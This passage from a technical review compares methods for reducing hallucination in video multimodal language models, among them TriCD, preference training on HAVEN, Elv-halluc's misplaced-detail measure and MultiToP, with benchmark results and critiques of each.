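In *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Zha and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose the distortion for each question. Their benchmark, OmniVCHall, has 823 videos and 9,027 questions, many of which combine several things a model can get wrong, such as an object's colour, its movement and the movement of the camera. Some of the multiple-choice questions include the option "All others are wrong", so a model cannot rely on picking the least bad description. People scored 95%, Qwen3-VL-8B 70%, InternVL3.5-8B 64% and VideoLLaMA3-7B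 62%.

The repair, TriCD, leaves the video model itself unchanged. Its controller chooses among eight distortions, including reversed frames, blur, greyscale and mirror images. A second component, similar to DINO-HEAL, strengthens prominent and moving regions. The adjusted score adds two corrections to the original:

adjusted = original + 0.8 × (strengthened − original) + 0.4 × (original − distorted).

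Both components learn by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. On the benchmark's test set, TriCD raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 67% to 73% and VideoLLaMA3-7B's from 60% to 67%. TCD, MotionCD and DINO-HEAL raised accuracy by only one or two points each. With TriCD, Qwen3-VL-8B improved most on multiple-choice questions that combined several factors, from 53% to 64%. TriCD also increased the average time per question from 3.9 to 9.1 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for TCD and MotionCD.

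Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 63% with randomly chosen distortions, four points below its score without any repair. Contrastive decoding therefore does not always correct for language priors. If the distorted video still contains the evidence needed to answer a question, subtracting the scores it produces can remove the effect of that evidence along with the effect of the prior.

The comparison with the older methods is uneven, however, because TriCD was trained on 70% of the same benchmark and the others had no training on it. Some of TriCD's advantage may come from learning patterns in OmniVCHall's questions, such as how often "All others are wrong" is correct. Training a different kind of small component on the same questions would show how much of the advantage comes from this. Xing and colleagues did not apply TriCD to InternVL3.5. OmniVCHall's fixed answer formats also cannot show whether a repaired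 model leaves more out of its descriptions.

### Preference training

Preference training, which Yoon and colleagues used to teach abstention, can also target hallucinated answers. Gao and colleagues, who built HAVEN, used it to correct a model's reasoning. They first trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO-7B on about 5,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning from an image-reasoning model, using single images repeated as frames in place of real videos. People then removed or corrected the hallucinated steps in the trained model's own reasoning. Using about 3,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues trained the model to prefer the corrected version to the original, with extra weight on the corrected passages.

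Accuracy on HAVEN rose from 45.3% to 52.9% after training. Telling the original model to reason first raised it to 49.6%, so more than half of the gain did not require training. The table breaks the results down by supposed cause of error, with averages weighted by the number of questions.

| Supposed cause | Original | Told to reason first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with prior knowledge | 50.8% | 53.4% | 58.1% |
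| In-context conflict | 15.9% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Capability, mainly counting | 38.8% | 41.4% | 38.9% |

The largest gain by far was on in-context conflicts, where the right reply is that there is no answer, while counting did not improve. This pattern supports the view that the original model answered too readily, but it does not show that training improved perception. Repeated still images are very unlikely to have taught the model to recognise movement.

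The share of inconsistent answers across versions of a question fell from 45.5% to 41.0%. The model also got more of the prior-knowledge questions right, so it was not simply abstaining more on everything. But HAVEN does not measure omissions from long descriptions or refusals of alarming but harmless questions.

### Details from the wrong part of the video

A model may recognise everything in a long video correctly and still attach a detail to the wrong event. *Elv-halluc* calls this a semantic aggregation hallucination. In one of its examples, a news programme includes a report on measles. In the true description, the screen behind the presenter shows a box of vaccine. One false version replaces the box with the flags of the United States and Ukraine, which appear elsewhere in the programme. Another replaces it with a COVID-19 test, which never appears. The model has to accept the true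 description and reject the false one.

If a model rejects the COVID-19 test but accepts the flags, it probably noticed the flags and put them in the wrong report. The benchmark measures this with

SAH ratio = (out-of-video accuracy − in-video accuracy) ÷ (1 − in-video accuracy).

A lower ratio is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall. A model with 60% out-of-video and 50% in-video accuracy has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 20%. If its out-of-video accuracy fell to 52% and its in-video accuracy stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 4%, although the model had only become worse.

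*Elv-halluc* uses preference training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to suppress these misplaced details and tests the result on Video-MME to check general accuracy. The model's attention patterns motivated this approach. When a false description contained a detail from elsewhere in the video, attention in the last ten layers shifted away from the right moment about twice as far as it did for a detail from outside the video. Attention in the first nine layers shifted almost not at all. *Elv-halluc* concludes that the model perceives the details correctly but fails to combine them.

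Across the models tested, those with better SAH ratios tended to score higher on a temporal grounding benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.74), but SAH ratios were barely correlated with Video-MME scores (0.10). Models may therefore attach details to the wrong event because they cannot find the right moment. *EVA* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The EVA system, which has a separate search step, had an SAH ratio of 5%, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the highest overall accuracy in the comparison. However, EVA's training changed more than its search, so the improvement cannot be credited to better grounding alone.

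### Fewer errors or fewer statements

Like ARGUS, the Vript-HAL benchmark scores detailed descriptions for unsupported content, which lowers precision, and omissions, which lower recall. *MultiToP* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare several repairs on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Method | VideoHallucer, both right | Precision | Recall | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.7% | 63.0% | 27.0% | 38 ms |
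| TCD | 50.5% | 64.0% | 25.3% | 88 ms |
| MotionCD | 42.8% | 64.4% | 25.5% | 92 ms |
| DINO-HEAL | 50.6% | 63.7% | 26.5% | 47 ms |
| MultiToP | 57.6% | 70.7% | 48.2% | 38 ms |

TCD, MotionCD and DINO-HEAL raised precision slightly and lowered recall, so their descriptions may contain fewer errors only because they mention less. MotionCD had a similar problem on yes/no questions, where it increased the model's lean towards "no" from 9 to 19 percentage points while the share of pairs with both answers right fell.

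MultiToP raised both precision and recall. It adds a small network that processes the visual tokens and the question before the model starts to answer. The network replaces the visual tokens it classifies as unreliable, about 20% of them in Qwen3-VL-4B, with one shared token made from their overall average and a learned adjustment. Training used 3,000 examples and left the video model unchanged. General accuracy did not fall, and it rose slightly on Video-MMMU (46.7% to 47.2%) and ActivityNet-QA (61.2% to 62.2%). After training, the repair adds almost no time and about 0.7 GB of memory.

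MultiToP raised recall by 21 points and precision by only 8. Its developers think some visual tokens mislead the language model, but if that were the only cause, the repair should mainly have removed false statements. MultiToP adds no new frames, so the model must already have received much of what it had been leaving out. The shared token may work partly as a learned instruction to describe more and answer more carefully.

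Two further results raise doubts about the explanation. During training, the developers guided the network to keep tokens from the most informative frames, but without this guidance the VideoHallucer score was still 56.4%. On VidHalluc, the event-ordering score rose from 56.5% to 86.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only from 50.0% to 52.7% for the 2B model and from 65.0% to 66.7% for the 8B model. For the explanation to hold, misleading tokens would have to be a major cause of ordering errors in the 4B model but a minor one in the other two. A direct test would be to replace randomly chosen visual tokens with the same shared token. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the added token and not from removing bad evidence.
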